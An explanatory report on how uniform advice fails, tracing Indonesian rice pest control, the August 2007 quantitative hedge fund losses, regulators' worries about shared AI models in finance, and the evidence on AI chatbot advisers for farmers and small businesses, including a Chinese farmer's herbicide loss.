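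In West Java, farmers used this approach against the white stemborer. With light traps and home-made rain gauges, they found that the moths flew after the first heavy rain of the season and died within a week if there was no young rice to lay eggs on. They persuaded surrounding villages to wait until the moths had gone before planting their seedbeds. Stemborers then affected less than 5% of the crop, compared with 25% in neighbouring areas. This advice was also uniform, and it worked because every farmer faced the same moths and the method depended on them all waiting together.

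Kenmore reports that farmers who completed a field school cut their insecticide applications from about 2.2 per season to 0.8, and Thorburn reports a similar drop, from 2.8 to less than one. Both report slightly higher yields and profits. But farmers who chose to attend may have been more willing to change than others, and the subsidy was ending at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison can overstate the schools' effect.

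Gershon Feder, who had earlier evaluated Training and Visit in India, and the economists Rinku Murgai and Jaime Quizon followed the same Indonesian farmers from 1991 to 1999. In 2004 they reported that the schools had had no significant effect on yields or pesticide use among graduates or their neighbours. One possible reason is that the programme got worse as it grew. Thorburn writes that after the agriculture ministry took it over in the early 1990s, staff worked to targets, standardised the lessons and sometimes reported schools that did not exist. Another possible reason is that the ban and the end of the subsidy had already removed most of the unnecessary spraying.

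Oudejans (1999), in *Studies on IPM Policy in SE Asia*, found that the FAO's programmes had a clear effect on the pesticide market in Indonesia but not in Malaysia or Thailand. That fits the view that national policy did more than training, although Indonesia's training programme also had about a million graduates by 1996.

### The relapse

The training programme ended in 1999, a year after Suharto resigned, and the government then opened the pesticide market. Between 2000 and 2012 the value of pesticide imports rose from $50 million to almost $300 million. Dealers offered shopkeepers bonuses and farmers free T-shirts, and held lotteries with trips to Mecca as prizes. Only about 2% of rice farmers and farm workers had ever attended a field school, but the agriculture minister said in 2006 that deregulation was safe because the schools had taught farmers to use pesticides properly.

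According to official figures, planthoppers infested about 24,000 hectares on Java in 2008, 224,000 in 2011 and 30,000 in 2012. Fox (2014), in *Fast-Breeding Insect Devastates Java's Rice*, puts the loss in 2011 at over 1.96 million tonnes. These figures are inconsistent, because even if every infested hectare had lost a full harvest of five tonnes, the total would be only 1.1 million. Thorburn thinks the official areas are probably much too low, since officials were still reluctant to report bad news, but Fox's figure may also be too high.

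Fox cites research from Bogor Agricultural University in which fields that farmers sprayed more often suffered more planthopper damage. But farmers spray more when they see more insects, so this is weak evidence without the earlier experiments. The government was also promoting hybrid rice, which planthoppers damage easily, and 2010 and 2011 were very wet. Thorburn attributes the drop in 2012 to resistant seed and dry weather, not to less spraying. Heavier insecticide use is a likely cause of the relapse, but the outbreaks before 1986 are stronger evidence that insecticide causes outbreaks.

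Indonesia's government again says the country is self-sufficient in rice. But in August, The Jakarta Post's *Drought, rising prices expose vulnerabilities in rice supply* (2026) reported that prices had risen for seven months despite large state stocks, and that a drought threatened the harvest. In September, the agriculture minister announced plans to spread new high-yielding seed across the country, according to Antara News' *Indonesia to expand high-yield rice seeds nationwide* (2026).

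The planthopper remains a concern. Republika's *Kementan Intensifkan Gerakan Pengendalian Hama, Amankan Produksi Padi di Cilacap* (2026) describes a ministry campaign against it in July in Cilacap, Central Java. Harian Jogja's *Wereng Ancam Panen Padi, Petani Kulon Progo Bergerak Serentak* (2026) reports that in November farmers and officials in Kulon Progo, near Yogyakarta, held a coordinated operation that included spraying. Observers had put about 30 hectares in one part of the district and 10 in another on alert, tiny areas compared with those of 2011. A local official said farmers had to act at the same time because planthoppers move from one field to the next. They do, but coordination also makes the choice of chemical more important. If all the fields are sprayed in the same week, a broad-spectrum insecticide would kill the planthopper's predators everywhere, whereas buprofezin would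 spare them.

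## The losses of quantitative funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds in the United States suffered record losses within a few days. Hedge funds are private investment funds for wealthy people and institutions, and nearly all those in trouble that week used computer models to choose their shares. Newspapers reported losses of 5 to 30% for the month, though the stock market as a whole rose on the first two days of the losses. The funds were competitors and kept their models secret, but they held many of the same shares, so when the prices of those shares fell, losses spread from one fund to the next.

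### Similar models and borrowed money

These funds ranked hundreds or thousands of shares by statistical signals, such as how cheap a share was relative to the company's profits. They bought the highest-ranked shares and sold short the lowest-ranked, meaning they borrowed those shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. A fund with equal amounts bought and sold short should be little affected when the whole market rises or falls. It earns the difference in performance between the shares it bought and the shares it sold short.

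That difference is usually small, so funds borrowed to enlarge it. A fund with 8:1 leverage has bought $4 of shares and sold another $4 short for each dollar of its own capital. If the shares it bought do 1% better than those it sold short, it gains 4% on its capital, and if they do 1% worse, it loses 4%.

In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) give two main reasons why separate funds had similar holdings. The funds' analysts found the same profitable patterns because they studied the same price and accounting data, and many of them used the same few commercial programs to measure risk. Managers who picked shares by hand had also adopted some of the same rules. The funds were therefore like the corn hybrids of 1970, which had different names but shared a component.

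### Reconstructing the week

Hedge funds don't publish their trades, so Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated how a simple strategy would have performed on US shares. Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, with larger positions in the shares furthest from the average. It usually makes money because hurried sellers push a share's price too low, and the price recovers once they have finished. It loses when the selling goes on for several days, so a sudden loss suggests somebody is closing a very large portfolio.

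The table shows the strategy's returns with $1 bought and $1 sold short per dollar of capital, and with 8:1 leverage.

| Day | Without extra leverage | With 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

In 2006 the strategy's daily returns had a standard deviation of 0.52%. Assuming the days were independent, the three-day loss of 6.85% was 7.6 times the three-day standard deviation, which should practically never happen. A fund running the strategy with 8:1 leverage would have lost a quarter of its capital by Thursday evening.

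Khandani and Lo think that one or more large funds quickly closed their positions on the Tuesday and Wednesday, probably because they needed cash. Losses on American subprime mortgages (home loans to risky borrowers) were mounting that summer, and shares are easier to sell than mortgage securities. The sales moved prices against every other fund with similar holdings. Those funds then cut their own positions, either out of caution or because their lenders required it, which caused further losses on Thursday.

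The rebound on Friday is the best evidence for this. If investors had learned something bad about the companies, prices would not have recovered. The losses were also worst on shares in medium-sized companies, which would have suited such funds best because the strategy earned little on the largest companies and the smallest were hard to trade in volume.

Khandani and Lo's second paper, also called *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (2011), simulates strategies closer to those the funds used. They ranked about 1,500 shares by five well-known signals, three for cheapness and two for recent growth in prices or profits, and simulated buying the top tenth and selling short the bottom tenth. The three cheapness portfolios had been losing money since early July. Trading was also unusually heavy in shares that ranked very high or very low. Before July, the rankings had never accounted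 for more than 5% of the differences in trading volume between shares, but in early August they accounted for over 10%. Khandani and Lo used prices at five-minute intervals to date the first burst of selling to 1 August, from about 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a larger one to the morning of 6 August.

They also found that it became harder to trade without moving prices. Market makers stand ready to buy when others want to sell. By 2007 hedge funds did much of this work, but unlike the exchanges' official market makers, they could stop at any time. Many seem to have stopped after losing money that week. In the simulation, a trader who bought on 8 or 9 August and held for five days gained 8 to 9% without extra leverage.

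The simulated strategies ignore trading costs and are much simpler than a real fund's. Khandani and Lo had no access to any fund's trades or loans, and they call their conclusions tentative. They cannot tell whether a lender forced the first sale or several managers independently decided to borrow less. In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry already knew the answer, but in the later paper they doubted that even the participants had seen the whole picture. Lo was chief scientific officer of an investment firm, so he had a stake in whether quantitative investing was judged to have failed. The simulations are stronger evidence about when the selling happened, and in which shares, than about who started it.

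### How one sale becomes everybody's loss

To see how the spiral works, suppose a group of funds has $80 billion of identical positions, half bought and half sold short, and $10 billion of its own capital. Lenders allow at most 8:1 leverage. Closing $1 billion of these positions means selling shares the funds own and buying back shares they sold short, which moves prices by 0.1% against everyone who still holds the same positions.

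Another fund with the same positions has lost money on mortgages and closes $10 billion of the shared positions, which moves prices by 1%. The group loses 1% of $80 billion, or $0.8 billion, leaving $9.2 billion of capital. At 8:1 leverage, that supports only $73.6 billion of positions, so the group has to close $6.4 billion, which moves prices by another 0.64%.

| Round | Price move against the group | Group's loss | Positions it must close |
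|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | $0.80 billion | $6.4 billion |
| 2 | 0.64% | $0.47 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 3 | 0.38% | $0.26 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 4 | 0.21% | $0.14 billion | $1.1 billion |
| All rounds | 2.5% | $1.8 billion | $14.7 billion |

The group loses 18% of its capital, compared with 8% if it had been able to keep its positions. With $20 billion of capital behind the same positions, leverage would have been 4:1, prices would have moved by about 1.5% in total, and the group would have lost less than 6%.

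In general, each price move is about k × L × P times as large as the one before, where k is the price move caused by closing $1 billion of positions, L is the leverage limit and P is the group's total positions in billions of dollars. Here the product is 0.001 × 8 × 80 = 0.64. If it is one or more, the price moves don't get smaller until the funds have closed enough positions to bring it below one.

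If prices then return to where they started, the group recovers about $1.6 billion of the $1.8 billion it lost, because it has only about $65 billion of positions left. The rest goes to whoever traded with it during the fall.

Khandani and Lo's simulated daily returns imply that a fund that started at 8:1 leverage and kept its positions the same size in dollars from Tuesday to Friday would have ended about 4% down. A fund that reduced its positions in line with its losses, to stay at 8:1, would have lost about 7%. Halving its leverage on Thursday evening would have raised the loss to about 16%, and closing all its positions that evening would have fixed it at 25%. Cutting positions was a sensible precaution for a single fund, but many funds probably did it before trading opened on Thursday, in response to the previous two days' losses, and together they made Thursday worse for all of them.

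### Were the models wrong?

Nothing in that calculation depends on whether the funds had picked the right shares. Khandani and Lo make the same point with an imaginary strategy that buys every share with an odd identification number and sells short every share with an even one. If enough funds followed it and one of them suddenly closed its positions, the others would lose money, even though the numbers carry no information about the companies.

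The simulated strategy also recovered after the dip and made money at about its earlier rate, which suggests that the pattern it relied on still held. But its average daily return, before trading costs, had fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, probably in large part because more funds were competing for the same profits. Funds typically made up for this by borrowing more. Matching the strategy's 1998 return at 2:1 leverage would have taken almost 9:1 by 2007. This borrowing made the funds more vulnerable to each other's sales.

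The comparison with August 1998 supports this. That month Russia defaulted on its debt and Long-Term Capital Management, a very large hedge fund that traded mainly in bonds, began to collapse, but Khandani and Lo's strategy was hardly affected. They suggest that in 1998 fewer firms traded both bonds and shares, less money was invested in share strategies of this kind, and the funds using them borrowed less.

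However, the funds' estimates of risk were wrong. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer said the firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A risk model is wrong if moves it treats as practically impossible happen repeatedly. The funds had estimated their risk from past prices, which included no episode in which many funds with the same holdings sold at once. Similarly, Indonesia's harvest records could not show what would happen once most farmers were spraying.

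Even a manager who saw the danger had little reason to borrow less. If every fund cut its leverage, all of them would be safer, but each would then gain by raising its own again. Lenders faced a similar problem, since a cautious lender would lose business to its rivals.

The harm came mainly from coupling through prices and debt. Pooling error had little to do with it, since no group of funds had unusual circumstances that called for different advice. The losses were worst for funds that had borrowed heavily and had to sell before Friday, and some of the losses may have reached pension savers with money in those funds.

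### What regulators say about shared AI models

Financial regulators now worry that AI could make many firms trade alike. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, raised this concern in a November 2024 report. It expects firms to use common models and data, partly because they may copy each other or find that only a few models are good enough. Some models may also improve as more people use them, which attracts still more users. And because developers often don't disclose their training data, firms may rely on the same sources without knowing it.

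Most financial firms that want a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) start from one that a technology company has trained, and may then adapt it with their own data. Many of these models have similar designs and were trained partly on the same web pages. The Board warns that they may produce similar outputs, which could worsen a market fall or make it harder to find buyers. In lending and insurance too, a shock to firms with the same models and data could affect the group "as if it were a single institution".

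The report does not present this as inevitable. If firms use language models mainly to draft documents and look up information, the effect on markets is likely to be minimal, and AI could even make markets more diverse by helping firms build strategies for individual clients. One of the report's warnings is close to what happened in 2007. If many firms switched off their automated systems at once in a crisis, they could make it worse, even though each had reason to take that precaution.

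A year later, the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) examined how well authorities could detect such a problem in advance. It drew on 28 or 29 survey responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most collected some data on the use of AI, but only a few collected any on whether AI was making markets move together. Fewer than half collected their data every year, and none more often. Some said it was hard to tell which part of a common market movement was due to AI.

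A list of which firms use which model would not be enough to predict a spiral like the one in 2007. The funds had separate, secret models, and the spiral depended on how much their holdings overlapped, how much they had borrowed and how quickly they would have to sell. Firms with rival AI models may be a large danger to each other if the models favour the same shares, while two firms with the same model pose little danger if one uses it to summarise reports and the other to trade.

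The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, published a paper on AI in April 2025. Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial stability in focus* (2025) reports that the committee was examining the growing use of AI in financial markets and in the main decisions of banks and insurers, as well as firms' dependence on AI suppliers. A parliamentary committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected this in April 2026 and said it was running simulations. The Bank was also working with other countries' authorities to understand how AI agents, programs that can act on their own, might affect trading.

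The Bank said its testing would focus on "herding", which usually means that traders copy each other instead of relying on their own information. Testing whether agents built on language models do this is useful, but it would miss what happened in 2007, when funds reached similar holdings separately. A fuller experiment would give the agents the same news, hide their trades from each other, and measure how often they choose the same shares. It would then let their trades affect prices and test different limits on borrowing. Borrowing matters because a fall in price would not force agents without debt to sell, even if they used the same model and had bought the same shares.

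Nobody has publicly traced a market crash to a shared AI model. This is only weak evidence that shared models are safe, because few authorities collect the data that would reveal such a link. Even though researchers have studied August 2007 trade by trade, nobody has publicly identified the fund that sold first.

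## AI advisers for farmers and small businesses

A chatbot can answer each farmer separately, at any hour, for far less than it costs to send an adviser to the farm. If its answers fitted each farm, uniform advice would be unnecessary. One well-documented chatbot, FarmerChat from the non-profit Digital Green, had reached 460,000 farmers and extension workers in five countries, according to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* So far, most of the evidence on farm chatbots is about whether farmers like them. The best evidence on how AI advice affects incomes comes from a trial with small businesses.

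### How FarmerChat answers a question

Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues (2024) describe in *Farmer.Chat* how the service worked in its first year. A farmer picks a crop from a menu and types or records a question. Software transcribes any recording and translates the question into English. A large language model identifies what the farmer wants to know and splits it into simpler questions. The service searches a library that Digital Green has built from training manuals, government guidelines, research papers and transcripts of farming videos, and ranks the passages it finds. The model uses the best passages, the farmer's location and the local weather to write an answer in English. Software translates the answer back and can read it aloud. In 2024 the whole process took about nine seconds. The service used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are now old.

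Digital Green translates through English because answers written directly in the farmer's language turned out worse. A farmer who types in English therefore avoids four steps that can lose the meaning: recognising the speech, translating the question, translating the answer and reading it aloud. If each step keeps the meaning 98% of the time and the mistakes are independent, 92% of questions come through all four intact. At 90% per step, as might happen in a language with few recordings to learn from, 66% do.

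Errors of this kind appeared in the pilots of the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP), which the Gates Foundation funded. Five teams, one of them led by Digital Green, built advisory chatbots for farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar between 2023 and early 2025. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, report that software made mistakes even in Hindi, which it generally handles well. One system transcribed a common pronunciation of "mushroom" as the word for mosquitoes and searched for the wrong thing. Translation models, including Google's, sometimes translated one spelling of "paddy" as "money". Such words are common on farms but rare in the general speech and text that the software learns from.

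Gikuyu, a Kenyan language, was harder. The teams recorded 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers, and the speech recogniser they trained on the checked recordings was the best available for Gikuyu at the time. But translation software produced much poorer results from its transcripts. Gikuyu has no standard spelling, the models wrote the marks above its vowels in different ways, and even small differences in the marks changed the translation.

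Minority contexts can also be missing from the library. In 2024 Kenya's library covered 16 subjects, including maize, coffee and dairy farming but not sorghum, millet or cassava. Nigeria's covered only maize, rice and soybean, while Ethiopia's ranged from teff to camels. About a quarter of questions got no answer. Singh and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify the reasons and found that 66% of these unanswered questions failed because the library held too little on the subject and 11% because it did not cover the crop. The rest had nothing to do with farming. So about one in six of all questions failed for lack of content, and one in 36 because the crop was not covered. The second figure probably understates the problem, because people whose crop is not covered have little reason to sign up.

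A chatbot that leaves a question unanswered is fairly safe, since the farmer knows to ask somebody else. The greater risk is that it answers anyway, from what its general model learned in training. Babu and Ramadugo (2026), in *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services*, write that general models often lack specific knowledge of crops, growing methods and regional languages, so their answers stay generic.

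Models that read images have had the same trouble. Chandran (2026), in *Western AI Models “Fail Spectacularly” in Farms and Forests Abroad*, a report for the news site Rest of World, describes how the scientist Catherine Nakalembe tried to map crops in western Kenya. Nakalembe had plenty of satellite images but could not use AI to analyse them because it did not recognise the local crops. Dozens of volunteers then wore helmet cameras and collected over five million images in two weeks, which Nakalembe used to train software to identify maize, beans and cassava. This single case concerns mapping rather than advice, but it suggests that missing data can sometimes be collected quickly once somebody tries.

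### What the farmer leaves out

When a farmer asks a chatbot how much nitrogen maize needs without mentioning the soil, the chatbot has the same problem the farm agency originally had. Unless it asks which kind of soil the farmer has, it can only recommend one dose for both kinds, however personal its reply sounds.

Farmers could often answer such a question, since those in western Kenya could tell good soil from bad fairly well without a laboratory. The AIEP teams added soil maps for Kenya to their chatbots, but location is a weaker substitute for the farmer's answer because a map will miss much of the variation between neighbouring plots. That variation was large in the Mexican trial of tailored advice.

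Collis and colleagues found it difficult to write test questions with a single right answer, because the right answer depended so much on what had grown on the plot before, how much fertiliser the farmer had already used, and which inputs the farmer could get and afford. They listed asking the farmer for missing information among the abilities that language models still needed to improve. Current models can do this if their operators instruct them to, so it is now more a matter of design than of ability.

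Many FarmerChat users struggled to think of follow-up questions and asked only one question on each topic, so from February 2024 the service offered suggestions that users could tap. At peak times these made up over 45% of all interactions. The suggestions help farmers get more out of the library, but they don't give the service any more information about the farm.

Farmers don't always supply the details themselves, either. Singh and colleagues had GPT-4 score over 20,000 questions for clarity, and it rated only 53% as clear even among the most active 5% of users. One of the unclear questions was "Coffee spraying". A human adviser would ask what the coffee was suffering from. In *Grounding AI in practice*, about 30 extension officers from seven African countries told Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju that they question and listen until they understand a problem the farmer has not fully put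 into words.

AI advisers can also miss a user's finances and social position. Jones-Garcia, Davis and Singaraju, in *Asking the right questions*, an account of a meeting of 20 specialists in April 2025, warn that "designing for the 'average' user flattens diversity". They note that AI tools typically do not look into a user's finances or gender, even though women, for example, are less likely to hold title to their land, which affects what advice they can act on. Farmers in the AIEP pilots faced similar limits. Among those who had not applied what they learned, half said they could not get or afford the inputs.

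### A survey of 800 farmers

The research firm 60 Decibels got that figure by surveying over 800 farmers who had used the AIEP chatbots. The survey's main measure was the net promoter score. Users rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend a service, and the score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less. The chatbots averaged 60. In the firm's surveys of other digital services for farmers, the average was 26 in Kenya, 40 in Bihar and 46 worldwide. Women gave the chatbots higher scores than men did.

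These are good results for satisfaction, but the survey did not measure yields or profits, and Collis and colleagues call for trials that do. About 30% of the farmers surveyed had a degree or similar qualification, a far higher share than among small farmers generally. A third of those surveyed said the information was not easy to understand. This was more common among those with less schooling, so a representative sample would probably have reported more difficulty.

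A farmer can also be pleased with wrong advice. One Kenyan lead farmer told Singh and colleagues that FarmerChat's answers were "100% correct". Users can judge whether an answer is clear and quick, but they learn whether it was right only after acting on it, if at all. Many FarmerChat users sensibly dealt with this by trying the advice on a small part of their own land before trusting it or passing it on.

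Operators' reports need similar care. The World Bank article says that another chatbot, Virtual Agronomist, produced profit gains of "up to 4.7 times". This is a best case, so it doesn't show how the average or worst-served farmer fared.

### Testing an adviser group by group

Developers can test a chatbot before any farmer acts on its answers by asking it questions with known answers. The AIEP programme compiled 114 such questions in English. Agronomists in Kenya and India chose some and took others from nearly 29,000 that farmers had asked. The agronomists then rated the answers of several language models. All the models received high marks, with no statistically significant differences between them.

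That result does not rule out serious failures in minority contexts, because the test was too small to detect them. If a model answers 85% of the 114 questions correctly, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. If the questions covered 19 crops equally, each crop would have six questions and a standard error of about 15 points. The test could then miss a model doing much worse on sesame than on maize. The questions were also in English, so the test did not cover the speech and translation steps where the pilots had gone wrong.

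Babu and Ramadugo describe a larger test, for a voice assistant aimed at Telugu-speaking farmers in India. The developers wrote more than 5,000 questions on over 100 crops and used them to choose between models. With about 50 questions per crop, the standard error for one crop falls to about 5 points. Dividing the questions among five regions would leave only about ten for each crop in each region. Digital Green has been building its own collection, which had 5,000 checked questions and answers for Bihar by April 2025. It estimates that 10,000 to 20,000 are enough for the main crops and languages, but that serving farmers with very different circumstances takes over 200,000.

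The mix of questions in a test matters as much as the number. In FarmerChat's first year in Kenya, dairy, chickens, coffee, potatoes and avocados accounted for 84% of questions. Suppose a chatbot were right 95% of the time on those five topics and 50% of the time on everything else. A test with the same mix of questions would give it a score of about 88%, and the operator's easiest way to raise that score would be to improve its answers on dairy even further. Testing every topic with the same number of questions, and publishing the lowest score beside the average, would remove the incentive to concentrate on the most popular topics.

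Testing the language model alone can miss failures elsewhere in the service. Kpodo (2026), in *Beyond the model*, argues that usefulness, ease of use and trust matter as much as technical scores. Users of one farm app had difficulty finding the temperature, price and language settings because they tapped the words beside the buttons instead of the buttons. A farmer who can't find the setting for their own language won't benefit from a model that answers well in it. The cheapest realistic test would be to have native speakers from each area ask their questions aloud on an ordinary phone and have a local agronomist mark the answers.

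### Three trials under way

Three large randomised trials will give better evidence, though none is due to finish before March 2027. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes a planned trial in Nakuru County, Kenya. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (Abate and colleagues, 2026) describes another, planned across 15 districts of the Oromia region. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) describes the third, in northern Nigeria. All three assign whole villages to treatments, which keeps farmers from passing the advice to neighbours in the comparison group.

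| Country | Villages | What the trial compares | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 600 | FarmerChat, a video meant to raise farmers' ambitions, both, or neither | March 2027 |
| Ethiopia | 317 | FarmerChat training for extension agents, the same plus encouragement to sign up farmers, or neither | January 2028 |
| Nigeria | 240 | Four versions of a fertiliser chatbot, three of which explain risk | December 2027 |

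The Kenyan trial is the most direct test of whether having the chatbot helps. Half of the villages get the chatbot, and the researchers will follow about 3,000 farmers over two seasons. The main outcomes are farmers' knowledge, use of advice, farming practices and sense of control over decisions. Yields and income are secondary.

In Ethiopia the second and third groups differ in who uses the chatbot. If training the agents alone does as well as signing up the farmers, that would suggest the chatbot works mainly as a reference book for human advisers. The trial will also examine whether the service reaches women and farmers in remote areas, but it may not be able to measure how much they gain. With the full sample of about 2,600 households, it can reliably detect a rise in farm revenue of about 21% or more. It could easily miss a 10% rise in revenue, which would match the increase in profits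 from the rice app in Nigeria. For a group that makes up a fifth of the sample, the smallest detectable rise could be as much as 47%, because estimates from smaller samples are less precise.

The Nigerian trial cannot show whether a chatbot is better than none, because all 1,680 households get one. In the comparison group, the chatbot recommends a fertiliser package and gives a single figure for the expected return. In the other groups, it also explains how returns vary with rainfall and prices, and some farmers watch an explanatory video or play an investment game with real payoffs. This comparison is worthwhile because a single average figure would have given many farmers in Busia too optimistic a picture.

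None of these trials compares a chatbot with the best standard recommendation for the area, as the Mexican trial did for tailored doses. They will also provide little evidence about correlated error. The Kenyan trial has thousands of farmers but only two seasons, so if a bad forecast or a mistake in the library affected everyone's advice in one season, the result would look like a general effect of the chatbot.

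### An AI mentor for Kenyan businesses

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, describe a completed trial of a similar adviser for small businesses. Between May and November 2023 they recruited 640 owners in Kenya, whose businesses included farms, restaurants and car washes. A randomly chosen half got a WhatsApp contact that connected them to GPT-4, which was instructed to act as a Kenyan business adviser. The other half got training guides from the International Labour Organization. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it is several generations out of date.

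The latest version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., *Management Science*) found no detectable average effect of an AI assistant on business owners' revenue or profit. But the half of owners whose businesses had been doing worse beforehand did nearly 10% worse with the assistant than without it, while the stronger half may have done over 15% better. The gap between the two effects was more than 0.2 standard deviations. An evaluator who looked only at the average would have missed the harm to the weaker half.

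The two groups asked similar questions, in similar numbers, and received similar advice. Both got a mix of generic tips, such as cutting prices or advertising more, and suggestions more specific to their circumstances. Weaker businesses more often followed the generic tips, which reduced their margins or raised their costs without bringing in enough customers. Stronger ones chose the advice that suited them. For example, a car wash started selling cold drinks to waiting customers, an internet café rented out gaming accessories, and another owner found a way to keep working through power cuts.

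The weaker businesses were half of the sample by construction, so this failure of uniform advice doesn't fit the usual case of a rare group underrepresented in the data. The assistant gave them useful ideas, but their owners lacked the experience to tell those ideas from the rest. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself, because owners chose which tips to follow, and the weak businesses may have been in trouble that made a price cut look unavoidable. The trial also covered only a few months, and some investments in advertising could take longer to pay off.

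Newer models would probably give fewer poor tips, but this might not close the gap, since the difference was in what owners did with the advice. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that some evidence suggests adding human coaches helps, and that the assistant cost only a few dollars per person.

Advice to cut prices also carries a risk that this trial was probably too small to measure. One shop that lowers its prices takes customers from its neighbours. If most shops in a market followed the same assistant's advice to cut prices, each would lose margin and none would gain many customers, so the advice would get worse as more shops took it.

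### Ten hectares of sesame in Chuzhou

In the summer of 2026 a 67-year-old farmer surnamed Wu lost 150 *mu* of sesame, about 10 hectares, in Chuzhou in eastern China. He had been asking a chatbot about farming for over a year. According to 凤凰网安徽's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), he only half believed it at first, but its answers had been good and he came to follow it completely. According to 愛傳媒's *全都問、全部信 陸農夫照著AI噴農藥 150畝芝麻枯死* (2026), on 10 July he asked about weeds in his rice, then about weeds and insects in his sesame, and then for a plan he could use with a spraying drone. The chatbot gave him a complete plan with two herbicides and two insecticides. Wu sprayed the whole field, and the next day the seedlings were dying along with the weeds. He expected to lose about 150,000 yuan.

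One of the herbicides, fomesafen, kills broad-leaved weeds in soybean fields, and sesame is also a broad-leaved plant. Local agricultural technicians said that farmers can use fomesafen around some other crops if they aim it at the weeds, but that spraying it over a whole field will kill the crop. When Wu asked the chatbot what had gone wrong, it identified fomesafen as the cause, so it had access to the relevant fact but had not used it when drawing up the plan.

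The plan looked tailored to Wu because it had the right crop, roughly the right area and the right machine. A plausible explanation for the mistake is that far more has been written about weeds in soybeans than in sesame, so the chatbot gave Wu an answer suited to soybeans. That would be pooling error, but nobody has confirmed it. The company told reporters that the software has no library of its own and combines public information from the internet. It said it would look for the source, but had not reported back when the story appeared.

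A small line at the top of the chat warned that the content might be wrong, but Wu had never noticed it. He said a reminder in the answer itself would have stopped him. A lawyer quoted by 愛傳媒 thought liability could depend on how clearly the company had warned Wu, what the pesticide dealer had told him and whether he had read the label. 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026) points out that Anhui province runs a telephone line on which agricultural experts answer farmers' questions, and that many townships have technicians who will visit the field. Testing the spray on a small strip first would have shown the problem overnight.

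Tom's Hardware's English-language report, *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops*, relied on a machine translation and misnamed the herbicide "flusulfasulfaether", a name no dealer would recognise. A farmer who received advice through the same software could not have looked up the product to check it.

Wu's case shows that a chatbot can make an expensive mistake, but it cannot show that the mistake was correlated across users. Suppose 1,000 sesame growers ask the same chatbot the same question every year, and each has a 1 in 50 chance of being told to use a herbicide that kills the crop. If the errors are independent, about 20 growers lose their crop each year. If the error is entirely common, all 1,000 lose their crop about one year in 50, and none do in the other years. Each grower's risk is 1 in 50 either way, so Wu's loss is equally likely in both cases.

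Telling them apart would require knowing what the chatbot told other sesame growers, which the news reports do not cover. IT之家's *67岁农民大伯误信AI推荐除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026) says that such incidents are not isolated, and that older people especially trust AI on medical, legal and farming questions. But many different mistakes would show only that errors are frequent, not that growers received the same wrong answer. A more direct check would be to ask the chatbot Wu's question 50 times, in different words and from different accounts, and count how often it recommends fomesafen. If it did so nearly every time, every sesame grower who asked would have been at risk at once. The company may have corrected the answer since, so only its own records could show what the chatbot was answering in July.

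### One extension agent for a thousand farmers

The strongest argument for farm chatbots is that most farmers now get very little advice of any kind. The World Bank estimates that there is usually one extension agent for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers. Davis and colleagues say the ratio in many countries is nearer one for 5,000, while the recommended ratio is one for 500. An agent who visited four farms a day, 250 days a year, could see 1,000 farmers once a year or 5,000 farmers once every five years.

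Extension agents often give generic advice too, which Davis and colleagues attribute to short visits and lack of money for travel and training. Some farmers told Singh and colleagues that they could ask FarmerChat as many questions as they liked, which they hesitated to do with a person. The World Bank estimates that combining AI with human advisers can cut the cost of extension from about $5 per farmer a year to under $1, though the same article gives a current figure of about $1.50. Even $1.50 is affordable in places that cannot pay for a large increase in staff.

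For a farmer who would otherwise have no adviser, an answer that is right for the average farm may well be an improvement, provided that a wrong answer can be corrected without much loss. Planting a little late is usually not ruinous, but spraying a whole field with the wrong chemical can be. Jones-Garcia and colleagues recommend referring farmers to a qualified person for pesticide doses, disease outbreaks and loans, which would keep scarce human advisers for the questions where a mistake would do the most harm.

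Chatbots can therefore reduce uniform advice, though not end it, when they collect details about the farm, can draw on local documents and work well in the farmer's language. Where any of these is missing, the farmer is likely to get something close to the standard answer, and may take it more seriously because it seems personal. Jones-Garcia and colleagues point out that one-to-one advice conflicts with the way farmers have usually learned, by watching and arguing with each other. Wu asked the chatbot about everything, but a neighbour who had grown sesame might have objected to the herbicide.

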